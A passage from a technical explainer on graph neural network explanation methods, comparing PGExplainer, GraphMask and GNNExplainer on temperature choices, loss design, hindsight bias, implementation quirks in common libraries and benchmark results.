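| 5 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At τ = 2 and ε = 0.1, for example, the logarithms contribute −2.20. Adding the logit of 2 gives −0.20, dividing by τ gives −0.10, and the sigmoid of −0.10 is 0.48. As the temperature approaches zero, the weight becomes 1 with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 0.88, and 0 otherwise. At any temperature, the weight also has a 0.88 probability of exceeding 0.5, because it does so whenever ε is above 0.12.

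### Choosing the temperature

A low temperature gives weights close to 0 or 1 but hardly any gradient. The weight changes with the logit at the rate $\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})/\tau$. For the edge above with ε = 0.5, this is about 0.1 at τ = 2 but only 0.00000002 at τ = 0.1. *Properties of the Concrete distribution* (2022) describes the opposite extreme, in which the distribution collapses to its centre as the temperature grows. For a single edge, the centre is a weight of 0.5 whatever the logit, so the weight carries no information about it.

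Luo and colleagues lower the temperature from 5 to 2 during training:

$$\tau^{(t)} = \tau_0\left(\frac{\tau_T}{\tau_0}\right)^{t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 5,\ \tau_T = 2$$

This works only if t is the fraction of training completed, as in DGL's example code. The temperature is then 3.16 halfway through training. If t were the epoch number, the temperature would fall below 1 by epoch 2.

Both ends of this range are high by Maddison and colleagues' standards. They prove that for a yes-or-no variable, a temperature of 1 or less guarantees that the weights don't cluster around some value between 0 and 1. Above 1, they do. Maddison and colleagues warn that a model can then come to depend on intermediate values and do worse when a user rounds them. For PGExplainer, this would be the "introduced evidence" problem again, with the GNN making the same prediction when an edge has a weight of 0.7 but not when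 the user keeps or deletes the edge outright. Maddison and colleagues leave the best temperature to experiment, and Luo and colleagues report that relatively high ones worked well.

Other researchers have run PGExplainer at different temperatures. DIG's default schedule goes from 5 to 1, and the comparison in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) used 0.1.

### Does the random noise help?

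In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Luo and colleagues tested the effect of the noise by drawing ε from a narrower range, between s and 1 − s. Setting s to 0 gives the original method, and setting it to 0.5 removes the noise. For an edge with a logit of 2 at temperature 2, an s of 0.3 keeps the weight between 0.64 and 0.81, and an s of 0.5 fixes it at 0.73.

On MUTAG, noise improved the explanations significantly and consistently. On Tree-Cycles, it improved on the noise-free version when s was between 0.1 and 0.3 (the paper gives this as a range for ε, but only s fits the design). Noise may help because the network has to find edges that preserve the prediction under many combinations of weights, whereas a noise-free run tests only one combination at a time. Luo and colleagues don't test this. DIG and DGL both include s as a setting called "sample bias", with a default of zero.

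### The training loop

Before training, PGExplainer extracts each training node's computation graph and runs the GNN on it to get the embeddings and the original prediction. Each epoch then goes through the training nodes one at a time. For each node, the MLP computes a logit for every edge in the computation graph, the concrete formula turns the logits into K randomly weighted graphs, and the GNN makes a prediction from each. PGExplainer compares these predictions with the original one, adds up the losses over all the nodes, and adjusts Ψ by gradient descent. The GNN's parameters stay fixed. For graph classification, the loop is the same but uses whole graphs instead of computation graphs.

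The loss is the sum of one cross-entropy for each sample k of each training instance i:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Psi) = \sum_{i,k} \mathrm{CE}\big(p_i,\, \hat{p}_{i,k}\big), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(p,\hat{p}) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log \hat{p}(c)$$

Here $p_i(c)$ is the probability the GNN gives to label c on the original graph of instance i, and $\hat{p}_{i,k}(c)$ is the probability it gives to c on the k-th sampled version. The sum over instances makes the explainer general, because a change to Ψ that helps with one node but hurts twenty others raises the total.

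PGExplainer's loss also has a different target from GNNExplainer's. GNNExplainer uses only the predicted label, so its loss keeps falling as the masked graph makes the GNN more confident in that label. PGExplainer's loss, as Luo and colleagues define it, uses the GNN's original probabilities and is lowest when the masked graph reproduces them. The GNN gave account B a probability of fraud of 0.82. If a masked graph raised this to 0.95, GNNExplainer's cross-entropy would fall from 0.20 to 0.05, but PGExplainer's would rise from 0.48 to 0.59. DIG and DGL don't follow the published formula for this target and use only the predicted label, as GNNExplainer does.

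Luo and colleagues train for 30 epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 0.003. Their algorithm listing updates Ψ once per epoch, so there are only 30 updates, and each parameter can move by about 0.09 in total. This limit is less restrictive than it would be for GNNExplainer, where each logit is a single parameter, because each logit in PGExplainer depends on thousands of parameters and many small changes can add up.

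DGL's code appears to contain a serious error in this loop. During training, it reads the GNN's probabilities through PyTorch's `.data` attribute, which disconnects them from the gradient. The cross-entropy still appears in the reported loss, but it can't change Ψ, so only the size and entropy penalties train the network. DIG's code keeps the probabilities connected to the gradient. Poor explanations from DGL's version may therefore be caused by this line rather than by the method.

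### Penalties on size and shape

Cross-entropy alone doesn't favour small explanations, so Luo and colleagues add GNNExplainer's two penalties, one for total size (with a coefficient of 0.05) and one for the entropy of the individual weights (with a coefficient of 1.0).

Luo and colleagues define the size penalty as the sum of the absolute values of Ω. In GNNExplainer's objective, Ω stands for the weights, but in PGExplainer it stands for the logits, so the penalty would raise the weights of edges with negative logits when it should lower them. For example, an edge with a logit of −3 has a weight of 0.05, and pulling its logit towards zero would raise the weight towards 0.5. DIG applies both penalties to the sampled weights instead, which is presumably what Luo and colleagues intended.

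Luo and colleagues varied the coefficients of both penalties from 0 to 5 on the five synthetic datasets. They found that PGExplainer remained competitive without any penalty on every dataset except BA-Community, where the entropy penalty was important. The wrong coefficients could still make explanations worse. The plotted explanation AUC stays between 0.96 and 0.97 on BA-Shapes, but the plots for BA-Community and Tree-Cycles use a scale from 0.4 to 1.0, and an AUC of 0.4 is worse than chance.

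Other implementations and papers use very different coefficients. The defaults in DIG and DGL are 0.01 for size and 0.0005 for entropy, so the entropy coefficient is 2,000 times smaller than Luo and colleagues'. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which deals with GNNs that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, reports running PGExplainer with size coefficients from 2 to 5 and entropy coefficients from 2 to 4. Some of the difference may come from whether the code sums or averages over edges. Even so, two papers that report results for "PGExplainer" may have trained it on quite different objectives.

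Luo and colleagues also propose two optional penalties, which they left out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair. The first is for users who already know how many edges they want. It charges only for weight above a budget B:

$$R_b = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} \hat{e}_{ij} - B\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so with a budget of six edges, a total weight of 8.5 gives a penalty of 2.5 and a total weight of 5 gives none. DGL implements a version of this penalty, but uses one number as both the coefficient and the budget. At the default of 0.01, the budget is a hundredth of an edge, so in practice the term is an ordinary size penalty.

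The other optional penalty encourages connected explanations. For two edges that share a node and have sampled weights $\hat{e}_1$ and $\hat{e}_2$, it is

$$H = -\,\hat{e}_1\log\hat{e}_2 \;-\; (1-\hat{e}_1)\log(1-\hat{e}_2)$$

The penalty is 0.33 when two neighbouring edges both have weight 0.9 or both have weight 0.1, and 2.08 when one has weight 0.9 and the other 0.1. It therefore discourages keeping one edge and dropping its neighbour, but doesn't favour keeping both over dropping both. The journal version computes the penalty from the probabilities σ(ω) instead of the sampled weights, which removes the sampling noise from this term.

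Luo and colleagues tested the connectivity penalty on a version of BA-Shapes with extra random edges. The edges PGExplainer selected tended to form one piece with the penalty, whereas without it PGExplainer selected edges inside the motif that didn't all connect. In the journal version, they also counted the separate pieces in explanations on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, and highlighted a drop in the average from 1.62 to 1.50. The ideal is one piece, so this removes about a fifth of the excess. The penalty is a poor fit for some graph-level predictions. For example, a mutagenic molecule can have two NO<sub>2</sub> groups far apart, and a correct explanation that includes both must have two pieces.

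### Applying the trained network to a new node

With PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer*, the user must first train the explainer on a range of nodes or graphs, and can then request an explanation for any one of them or for a new one.

To explain a new node w, PGExplainer extracts w's computation graph, runs the GNN on it to get the embeddings, and passes each edge's three embeddings through the MLP. In DIG and DGL, it adds no noise at this stage and the weight of each edge is σ(ω), so an edge with a logit of 2 always gets a weight of 0.88. The user can then keep the edges with the highest weights. Once trained, PGExplainer is much faster than GNNExplainer because it needs one pass instead of hundreds of epochs.

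In the earlier example of nodes u and w, a rule based on disputes and a rule based on trading partners both fitted the logits of u's four edges, which were 3, 3, −3 and −3. Suppose that a neighbour's embedding contains a number d, which is 1 if the neighbour has disputes and 0 if not, and a number p, which is 1 if it has many trading partners and 0 if not. An explainer that computes either ω = 6d − 3 or ω = 6p − 3 reproduces u's logits exactly. If u is the only training node, the loss is the same for both, so PGExplainer could learn either rule for new edges.

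Suppose that the GNN relies on disputes, and that the training set also includes a node whose neighbours have disputes or many partners, but not both. The rule based on partners would remove the edges that this node's prediction needs, so the cross-entropy would rise and gradient descent would move Ψ towards the rule based on disputes. For w, that rule gives a weight of 0.95 to each of the two edges that lead to accounts with disputes and 0.05 to each of the other four.

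Sharing one function also makes the explanations consistent for the ten identical nodes for which either a left or a right edge was enough. If the left and right edges have different embeddings, PGExplainer may score one side higher, but it then scores the same side higher for all ten nodes.

For two nodes with identical computation graphs to get exactly the same scores, the GNN has to compute embeddings on the extracted computation graph, as it does in Luo and colleagues' algorithm. In the full toy network, D's final embedding is 14.25, but in B's computation graph, which doesn't include E, it is 7.25. The values differ because D is at the edge of B's computation graph, and its full-graph embedding depends on accounts too far away to affect B. If PGExplainer used full-graph embeddings, two nodes with identical computation graphs could get different explanations because of accounts that don't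 affect how the GNN classifies them.

### What the embeddings must contain

PGExplainer needs the GNN's embeddings both during training and when explaining predictions. Training also requires weighting the messages along each edge and computing gradients through the GNN. An outside auditor who can only submit a graph and receive a label therefore can't train it. The explainer is also specific to the GNN it was trained on, because another GNN may encode the same information in different positions of the embedding.

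PGExplainer can explain a new node well only if the embeddings distinguish the edges that matter from those that don't. If two edges have the same three embeddings, the MLP must give them the same weight. The embeddings may lack information that the GNN used, because the GNN classifies v using its neighbours' vectors from earlier layers, while PGExplainer receives only the vectors from the last layer. Training shapes those last-layer vectors mainly for classifying each neighbour itself, so they may no longer contain what the neighbour passed to v. The MLP may also score edges poorly when a new node's embedding is unlike any in the training set, because it was not trained on such edges.

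In the journal version of their paper, Luo and colleagues tested whether a different explainer network would extract more from the embeddings. On four datasets, they replaced the two-layer MLP in turn with a linear model, a three-layer MLP and a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN that would combine information from neighbouring nodes again. The results changed little, and the GCN brought no improvement. Luo and colleagues argue that a simple function is enough to pick out the relevant edges because the embeddings already combine node features with the structure of the graph.

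The success of the linear model deserves a closer look, because a linear model can't use $z_v$ in the way that the design intended. Its logit has the form

$$\omega_{ij} = a\cdot z_i + b\cdot z_j + c\cdot z_v + \text{constant}$$

Within one explanation, $z_v$ is the same for every edge, so the term $c\cdot z_v$ raises or lowers all the logits equally and leaves their order unchanged. A linear explainer therefore can't rank C–D above a second edge when explaining one node and below that edge when explaining a different node. If it does as well as the MLP on a node-classification dataset, finding the planted motifs there requires little or no change in how edges are ranked from one target node to the next.

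The labels in the synthetic graphs are a likely reason. In BA-Shapes and the other three node-classification graphs, a node's label shows whether it belongs to a motif. Luo and colleagues' GNN predicts that label by applying a single linear layer and a softmax to the node's embedding. A linear explainer can score both ends of an edge with much the same calculation, which gives edges between two motif nodes the highest scores. The explainer would then get a high explanation AUC even if it had learned only where the motifs are, and not which edges the GNN used to classify v.

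## Can fitting each prediction separately pick the wrong edges?

GNNExplainer's mask can be wrong even about the prediction it was fitted to. The optimiser searches for the smallest set of edges that reproduces a known prediction, but the GNN may have used many more. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) make this argument in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* and propose a learned explainer, GraphMask, as the remedy.

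### A counting task

To test this, Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a task with a known correct explanation. Each graph is a star, with 6 to 12 outer nodes each joined to a centre node by one coloured edge. Each query consists of two colours, x and y, and the GNN predicts whether the star has more x edges than y edges. Their trained GNN gets every example right.

Suppose a star has three x edges, two y edges and four edges of other colours.

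| Edges kept | x edges | y edges | More x than y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine | 3 | 2 | yes |
| one x edge | 1 | 0 | yes |
| all except one x edge | 2 | 2 | no |
| none | 0 | 0 | no |

The GNN has to count all the x edges and all the y edges to be right on every star, so the correct explanation here is those five edges. But one x edge is enough to produce the same prediction. *Erasure search*, which looks for the largest set of edges it can remove without changing the prediction, therefore removes the other eight. When the correct answer is no, it removes every edge, because the GNN also predicts no for an empty star. GNNExplainer also penalizes larger explanations, and it too keeps a single x edge in the example that Schlichtkrull and colleagues plot.

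They call this error *hindsight bias*. A sister paper on language models, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020), shows it in a real task. The model had to find where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, using a passage that describes both teams' arrangements. Erasure search kept little more than the answer, Stanford University, and discarded the question. The model can still give that answer when it receives almost only those words, because it has nothing else to choose, but with the full passage it needed the question to tell the two teams apart.

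The single x edge would have been enough for the prediction, but it misleads a reader who takes it for what the GNN used. An analyst who saw only that edge would think the y edges were irrelevant, although one more of them would change the answer to no. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves a related result, that explanation methods in general can leave out features that count against the predicted class if they start from that class, and so make it look more likely than it is.

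Fidelity doesn't reveal the error in this example. Keeping only the x edge preserves the answer, and removing only that edge changes it by creating a tie. If fidelity is computed only from the predicted label, the one-edge explanation gets a perfect fidelity− of 0 and a perfect fidelity+ of 1. The correct five-edge explanation gets the same scores and is less sparse.

### How GraphMask computes its gates

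GraphMask has a gate for every edge at every layer, so it can keep an edge in one round of message passing and drop it in another. A small network g computes the gate of the edge from u to v at layer k:

$$z_{u,v}^{(k)} = g_\pi\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\, h_v^{(k-1)},\, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)$$

The first two inputs are the vectors of the two nodes before layer k, and the third is the message along the edge. The network has one hidden layer and uses the same parameters π for every edge and graph, with separate weights for each GNN layer.

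This design has two safeguards against hindsight bias. GraphMask trains g on many graphs, so g can't tune a gate to suit one prediction. It also gives g no *look-ahead*, so g receives only the vectors the GNN has when it computes the message, and nothing from later layers or the final prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the whole strategy "amortisation", although the word usually refers only to sharing parameters.

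### Why GraphMask replaces messages

When a gate closes, GraphMask puts a learned *baseline* vector in place of the message:

$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

Each layer has one baseline $b^{(k)}$, which contains no information about any particular edge.

Deleting the edge instead could change the GNN's prediction for a reason unrelated to the message. Suppose a node averages messages of 3, 6 and 9 from three neighbours, which gives 6. Deleting the first two edges raises the average to 9. Keeping the edges but setting their messages to zero lowers it to 3. Replacing each of the two messages with a baseline of 5 gives 6.3, close to the original. A GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may also behave unpredictably on nodes with few, so deleting an edge may change the prediction even if its message is useless.

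*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares deleting an edge with zeroing its message. The two are equivalent in a GNN that only sums its messages, but they can differ when the GNN divides by the number of neighbours or uses attention. The paper ranked edges twice with the same method, once assuming deletion and once assuming zeroed messages. In nine of eleven combinations of dataset and GNN, each ranking scored higher when edges were removed in the way it assumed. GraphMask never deletes edges, so its explanations could score lower in a test that does, but the paper did not test GraphMask.

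### Gates that close completely

A gate that is almost closed still lets some of the message through, and PGExplainer's concrete distribution never gives a weight of exactly 0. GraphMask uses the *Hard Concrete* distribution. It draws a weight s as PGExplainer does, with a logit that g computes, then stretches the range of s beyond 0 and 1 and cuts off the ends:

$$z = \min\big(1,\, \max(0,\; s\,(r-l) + l)\big)$$

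Here l and r are the limits of the stretched range. (The paper prints this formula with l and r swapped, so that a high logit would close the gate.)

Schlichtkrull and colleagues set the temperature to 1/3. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer* uses the same temperature and limits of −0.2 and 1.2. With these values, a gate with a logit of 2 is fully closed in 7% of draws, fully open in 80% and partly open in 13%. GraphMask adds 2 to every logit so that most gates start open, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues found essential for learning.

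### Fewest edges within a tolerance

GraphMask minimises the number of gates above zero, known as the L<sub>0</sub> norm. An edge with a weight of 0.01 adds a hundredth as much to GNNExplainer's size penalty as an edge with a weight of 1, but GraphMask counts both as whole edges. This count has no useful gradient, but its expected value does, because the probability that a gate is above zero changes smoothly with the gate's logit.

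The objective also limits how far the masked GNN's output may differ from the original:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi,\,b}\; \sum_{(G,X)\in\mathcal{D}} \left( \sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{(u,v)\in E} \mathbb{1}\big[z_{u,v}^{(k)} \neq 0\big] \;+\; \lambda\Big(D\big[f(G,X)\,\|\,f(G_S,X)\big] - \beta\Big)\right)$$

The divergence D measures how much the outputs on the full graph G and the masked graph $G_S$ differ. The tolerance β is 0.03 in all of Schlichtkrull and colleagues' experiments. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ sets how heavily training penalizes a divergence above β. While the divergence is above β, training raises λ until preserving the output matters more than closing gates. Once the divergence is below β, λ falls and GraphMask can close more gates.

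In the toy payment network, the GNN gives account B a fraud probability of 0.82. Keeping only B–C and C–D changes this to 0.78, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.005, which is within the tolerance. Keeping B–C alone gives a divergence of 0.15, and every other pair of edges gives at least 0.03. The smallest acceptable explanation is therefore B–C and C–D, if dropped messages count as zero. GNNExplainer could also find this pair, but only with a suitable penalty per edge. With GraphMask, the user instead sets how much the output may change.

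Training starts with gates only in the GNN's top layer, then adds gates to the lower layers one layer at a time. The GNN's own parameters stay fixed. To explain a new graph, GraphMask runs the original GNN to get the node vectors and messages, computes all the gates, and runs the GNN again with the masked messages.

### Results on the counting task

Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared GraphMask with four other methods and also tested a "non-amortised" version of it, which has no network g and fits every gate directly to the prediction it explains. In the table, *precision* is the share of kept edges that belong to the correct explanation, *recall* is the share of the correct explanation's edges that the method kept, and F<sub>1</sub> combines the two.

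| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F<sub>1</sub> (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, non-amortised | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

GNNExplainer and erasure search score almost the same. Both keep only useful edges, but only about one in six of them.

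Integrated gradients also explains each prediction separately, yet it reaches 90.8. It raises the edge weights gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way. It doesn't search for a small sufficient set, so nothing makes it discard the second and third x edges. Hindsight bias therefore comes from searching for the fewest edges that preserve each prediction, not merely from explaining predictions one at a time.

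Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed the task to expose this fault, so the size of the gap is little guide to other tasks. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, help show where to expect the fault. They call the smallest subgraph that preserves a label a *trivial explanation*. If the label depends only on whether the graph contains some motif, such as a house, a trivial explanation of a positive prediction is sound, because adding back any of the other edges can't change the label. Most of the standard test graphs are built around motifs, so a high explanation AUC on them is little evidence that an explainer avoids hindsight bias.

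For other rules, trivial explanations can be uninformative. Azzolin and colleagues compare a classifier that checks whether a graph has any edge with one that checks whether every node has a neighbour. On any graph that both classify as positive, a single edge is a trivial explanation for either, so a user can't tell from the explanation which rule the classifier follows.

### Shared parameters or no look-ahead?

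We can't tell from the 58-point gap between the two versions of GraphMask which safeguard matters, because the non-amortised version has neither. The task's GNN also has only one message-passing layer, so GraphMask has no later layer to withhold and withholds only the centre's final vector and the prediction computed from it.

We can work out what each safeguard should contribute from the details of the task. All nodes start with the same vector, which encodes the query, and a message depends only on that vector and the edge's colour. The network g therefore receives identical inputs for all three x edges and has to give them the same logit, so it can't keep one and drop the other two. It also can't drop the y edges, because the same rule would give wrong answers on stars where y edges are in the majority.

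Now suppose g also received the centre's final vector, which reveals the answer. Then g could keep the x edges and drop the y edges when the answer is yes, and drop every edge when it is no.

| Method | Kept when the answer is yes | Kept when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| a separate fit for each star | one x edge | nothing |
| shared parameters with look-ahead | all x edges | nothing |
| shared parameters without look-ahead | all x and y edges | all x and y edges |

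This is an inference from the setup, and neither paper tests the middle row. De Cao and colleagues warn that look-ahead makes an information-bottleneck method prone to hindsight bias, but for their comparison on the Broncos question they used a version of that method that fits each example separately. Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed the look-ahead when they adapted the method to graphs.

PGExplainer belongs in the middle row. It shares parameters but lacks the second safeguard, because it reads the GNN's final embeddings. (On the counting task, it would also need the edge colours as an extra input, because the node embeddings don't distinguish one outer node from another.) Its explanations could therefore show hindsight bias on tasks that involve counting or comparing. This too is an inference, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe PGExplainer as concurrent work and didn't test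 it.

More generally, shared parameters may not be enough to remove hindsight bias. An explainer network that could compute anything from the whole graph would do best on its training objective by reproducing the optimal mask for each instance, including that bias. Azzolin and colleagues prove a similar result for *self-explainable* GNNs, in which one shared network selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph alone. They show that, assuming perfect accuracy and yes-or-no selections, several common training objectives reach their minimum exactly when every explanation is trivial.

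Joint training can make the selections even worse. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied explainers that train a shared selector together with a new predictor. One of them, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor then identified the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show which digit it came from, but the selector sees the whole image and can encode the answer in the pixel's position. The paper also proves that such explainers omit features that determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. The explanation would then show the scan or the X-ray and omit the blood test. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends this analysis to "switch features", whose values determine how the output depends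 on the rest of the input.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, construct a similar failure on graphs, using a task much like the coloured stars. The GNN must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. A shared selector can count the colours and then give the violet node as the explanation for "more blue" and the green node otherwise. The classifier gets every graph right, although the explanation never includes a red or blue node. In experiments with three self-explainable GNNs on four datasets, they trained the selectors to give irrelevant explanations of this kind. This succeeded almost fully in 11 of 12 cases and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. They also found such explanations in models that nobody had manipulated.

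GraphMask is much less vulnerable to this kind of code because it explains a GNN whose parameters are fixed, so the GNN can't learn to read one. The baselines are still a risk because GraphMask trains them along with the gates, and a baseline fitted to a single example can store that example's answer, which a baseline shared by thousands of examples can't do for each of them. De Cao and colleagues saw this happen with DiffMask, a similar method that masks the words and internal vectors of a language model. Without amortisation, DiffMask masked every internal vector at every layer, because it had learned a baseline that produced the right output for the one example it was fitted to. Part of non-amortised GraphMask's poor score may have the same cause.

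De Cao and colleagues also show that an explanation depends on the gates' inputs. In their version of the counting task, a model decides whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. Gates that received only the initial vectors of the digits kept the whole list, because those vectors don't encode which digits are in the query. Gates that also received the next layer, which combines each digit with the query, kept exactly the 8s and 1s. In a deep GNN, gates near the top receive vectors that may already contain most of the answer, so withholding later layers probably does less to keep the answer from them.

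Sharing parameters and preventing look-ahead are not sufficient either. The adapted information bottleneck does both, but its F<sub>1</sub> was only 52.6. It made different errors, keeping many irrelevant edges and missing about half of the useful ones. It adds noise to messages through partly open gates, and a user has to choose a cut-off to turn those gates into an explanation. GraphMask's gates end up close to 0 or 1 without a cut-off.

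### Question answering

Schlichtkrull and colleagues next applied GraphMask to a three-layer GNN for WikiHop, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. Three types of edges connect mentions that match in wording, occur in the same document or refer to the same thing. A fourth type, "complement", connects all remaining pairs.

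GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and the GNN's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Across five training runs, agreement on which edges to keep had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each run keeps 27% of the edges, two runs make the same decision for about 86% of edges, compared with 61% by chance. About a quarter of the edges one run keeps would be missing from another.

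A real task has no known correct explanation, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared how the methods distribute importance over the three layers. They then removed all the edges from one layer at a time.

| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask, share of importance | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| Integrated gradients, share of importance | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |
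| GNNExplainer, share of importance | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy without the layer's edges | 33.1% | 41.6% | 52.0% |

Removing the bottom layer does the most damage, and only GraphMask ranks that layer first. Non-amortised GraphMask resembles GNNExplainer, with 0.4% of its kept edges in the bottom layer and 91.0% in the top. Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected GNNExplainer's masks and found that it usually kept only top-layer edges leading to the predicted answer. These edges are enough to reproduce the prediction once it is known, like the answer span in the Broncos example. Integrated gradients also ranks the layers wrongly, but because it underestimates information that has to pass through several partly open gates.

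Two details weaken this check. GNNExplainer as published uses one mask for all layers, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues must have modified it to get a score for each layer. The accuracy figures also seem to include the disruption that GraphMask's baselines are meant to prevent. Removing the bottom layer alone gave an accuracy of 33.1%. In a separate test, they dropped even the edges that GraphMask had kept, at every layer, and accuracy was still 45.2%. Removing one layer shouldn't lower accuracy more than removing all three, so the three-layer test probably replaced the dropped edges with baselines and the single-layer test didn't. The bottom layer may still matter most, but the fall of 26 points probably overstates how much.

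The edges that GraphMask keeps seem to be useful. Dropping a random quarter of them lowers accuracy from 58.6% to 55.2%, whereas dropping the 73% of edges that GraphMask rejects lowers it by only 0.4 points.

The kept edges also suggest how the GNN works. It uses complement edges heavily in the bottom layer and never afterwards, perhaps to gather context before it follows more specific links. GraphMask also kept some edges between mentions that refer to the same thing, mostly where the wording of the two mentions differed, although an earlier test had found little benefit from such edges. Kept edges connected the query to the predicted entity in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%, so the GNN apparently collects evidence for the wrong answers too. An explainer that keeps only the edges leading to the predicted answer would miss this.

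### Semantic role labelling

The other real task was semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. The graph's edges are grammatical links between words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested a GNN alone and a GNN preceded by an LSTM, a network that processes words in order.

| Model | Edges kept | F<sub>1</sub> before masking | F<sub>1</sub> after masking | Agreement across runs (kappa) |
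|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and GNN | 4% | 87.1 | 86.6 | 0.79 |
| GNN only | 16% | 83.8 | 83.1 | 0.74 |

These GNNs already multiply each message by a learned weight between 0 and 1, but the weights apparently adjust the scale of messages and don't indicate which ones matter. Dropping the 42% of messages with the lowest weights reduced F<sub>1</sub> by 16.1%, far more than when GraphMask removed 96% of messages.

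GraphMask also found that the GNN-only model relied more on paths of grammatical links as the distance between a predicate and its argument grew. The model with the LSTM relied on them less as the distance grew, but only when the predicate was a noun. Neither result tests for hindsight bias, because nobody knows which links the models really used.

### GraphMask in later comparisons

GraphMask has done poorly in two recent comparisons, but neither repeats the counting task. Nerini and colleagues ranked it last in "effective compactness", a measure related to fidelity. They also found that its results varied between runs and that it was roughly 100 to 10,000 times slower than the fastest explainers. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) found GraphMask less faithful than GNNExplainer and an attention-based method on GNNs that coordinate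 groups of agents. It attributed this to GraphMask's yes-or-no gates, which can't express degrees of influence.

The slowness and instability that Nerini and colleagues report are odd for a learned explainer, which should need little more than two runs of the GNN and return the same answer each time. They are consistent with the version of GraphMask in PyTorch Geometric, which trains new gates for each explanation, for 100 epochs per layer by default, using only the instance being explained. The edges of that instance still share one network, but the explainer learns nothing from other instances. On the star with three x edges and two y edges, it could keep the x edges and drop the y edges, because it would not train on other stars where the y edges matter.

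The code departs from the paper in other ways. It resets λ in every epoch, so the multiplier never adapts and the tolerance becomes an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight. It normalises every message and replaces negative values with zero before applying the gate, which changes the GNN it is supposed to explain. It also averages the yes-or-no gates over the layers. With three layers, an edge can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so many edges tie and the ranking is poor. A low score for "GraphMask" in a benchmark that uses this code is therefore weak evidence about the amortised method that Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested.

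## How accurate and how fast are learned explainers on unseen nodes and graphs?

On the standard test graphs, a trained PGExplainer usually finds the planted motif better than GNNExplainer, which is fitted again for each prediction, and it takes only milliseconds per prediction. Real graphs rarely have a known motif, and both explainers do less well on measures of faithfulness there.

### Training on a few instances and testing on others

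To measure how well PGExplainer transfers, Luo and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 30 instances from each of the five synthetic datasets. They split the remaining instances equally into a validation set, for tuning the explainer's settings, and a test set. With more training instances, the test AUC rose and varied less between runs, but even a few instances were enough for fairly good explanations.

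The runs with one training instance come closest to directly measuring how well a single fit transfers. GNNExplainer can't be tested this way because its mask has no weights for another node's edges. PGExplainer learns a function that applies to any edge, even from one instance, but several functions may fit that instance equally well, as with node u earlier. If extra instances rule out the wrong functions, the AUC should rise, as it did. The spread should also shrink, because the result depends less on which instances are used for training.

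PGExplainer's results in this test depended on more graphs than those in its training set. On BA-2motifs, a run with 30 training graphs leaves 485 graphs for validation and 485 for testing. Luo and colleagues say that tuning on the validation set made some scores higher than in their main results, but they don't say what they tuned for. If it was AUC, they had to know the motif edges in all 485 validation graphs, whereas someone using a GNN in practice usually doesn't know the correct edges in any graph.

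The test instances also closely resemble the training ones. In BA-Shapes, for example, the five nodes of a house have overlapping computation graphs. If the 30 training nodes are a random sample of the 400 house nodes, about 27% of the remaining house nodes share a house with a training node, and the rest belong to houses of the same shape. On the four node-classification datasets, the test nodes are new to the explainer but not to the GNN. The test therefore shows that PGExplainer can recognise more copies of a motif, but it doesn't measure how well PGExplainer works on a different motif or a changed graph.

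### Scores on the planted motifs

In their main comparison, from 2020, Luo and colleagues explained the GNN that Ying and colleagues had designed for GNNExplainer. The 2024 journal version repeats the comparison with a standard GCN. The table gives the explanation AUC, where a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, original GNN | PGExplainer, original GNN | GNNExplainer, GCN | PGExplainer, GCN |
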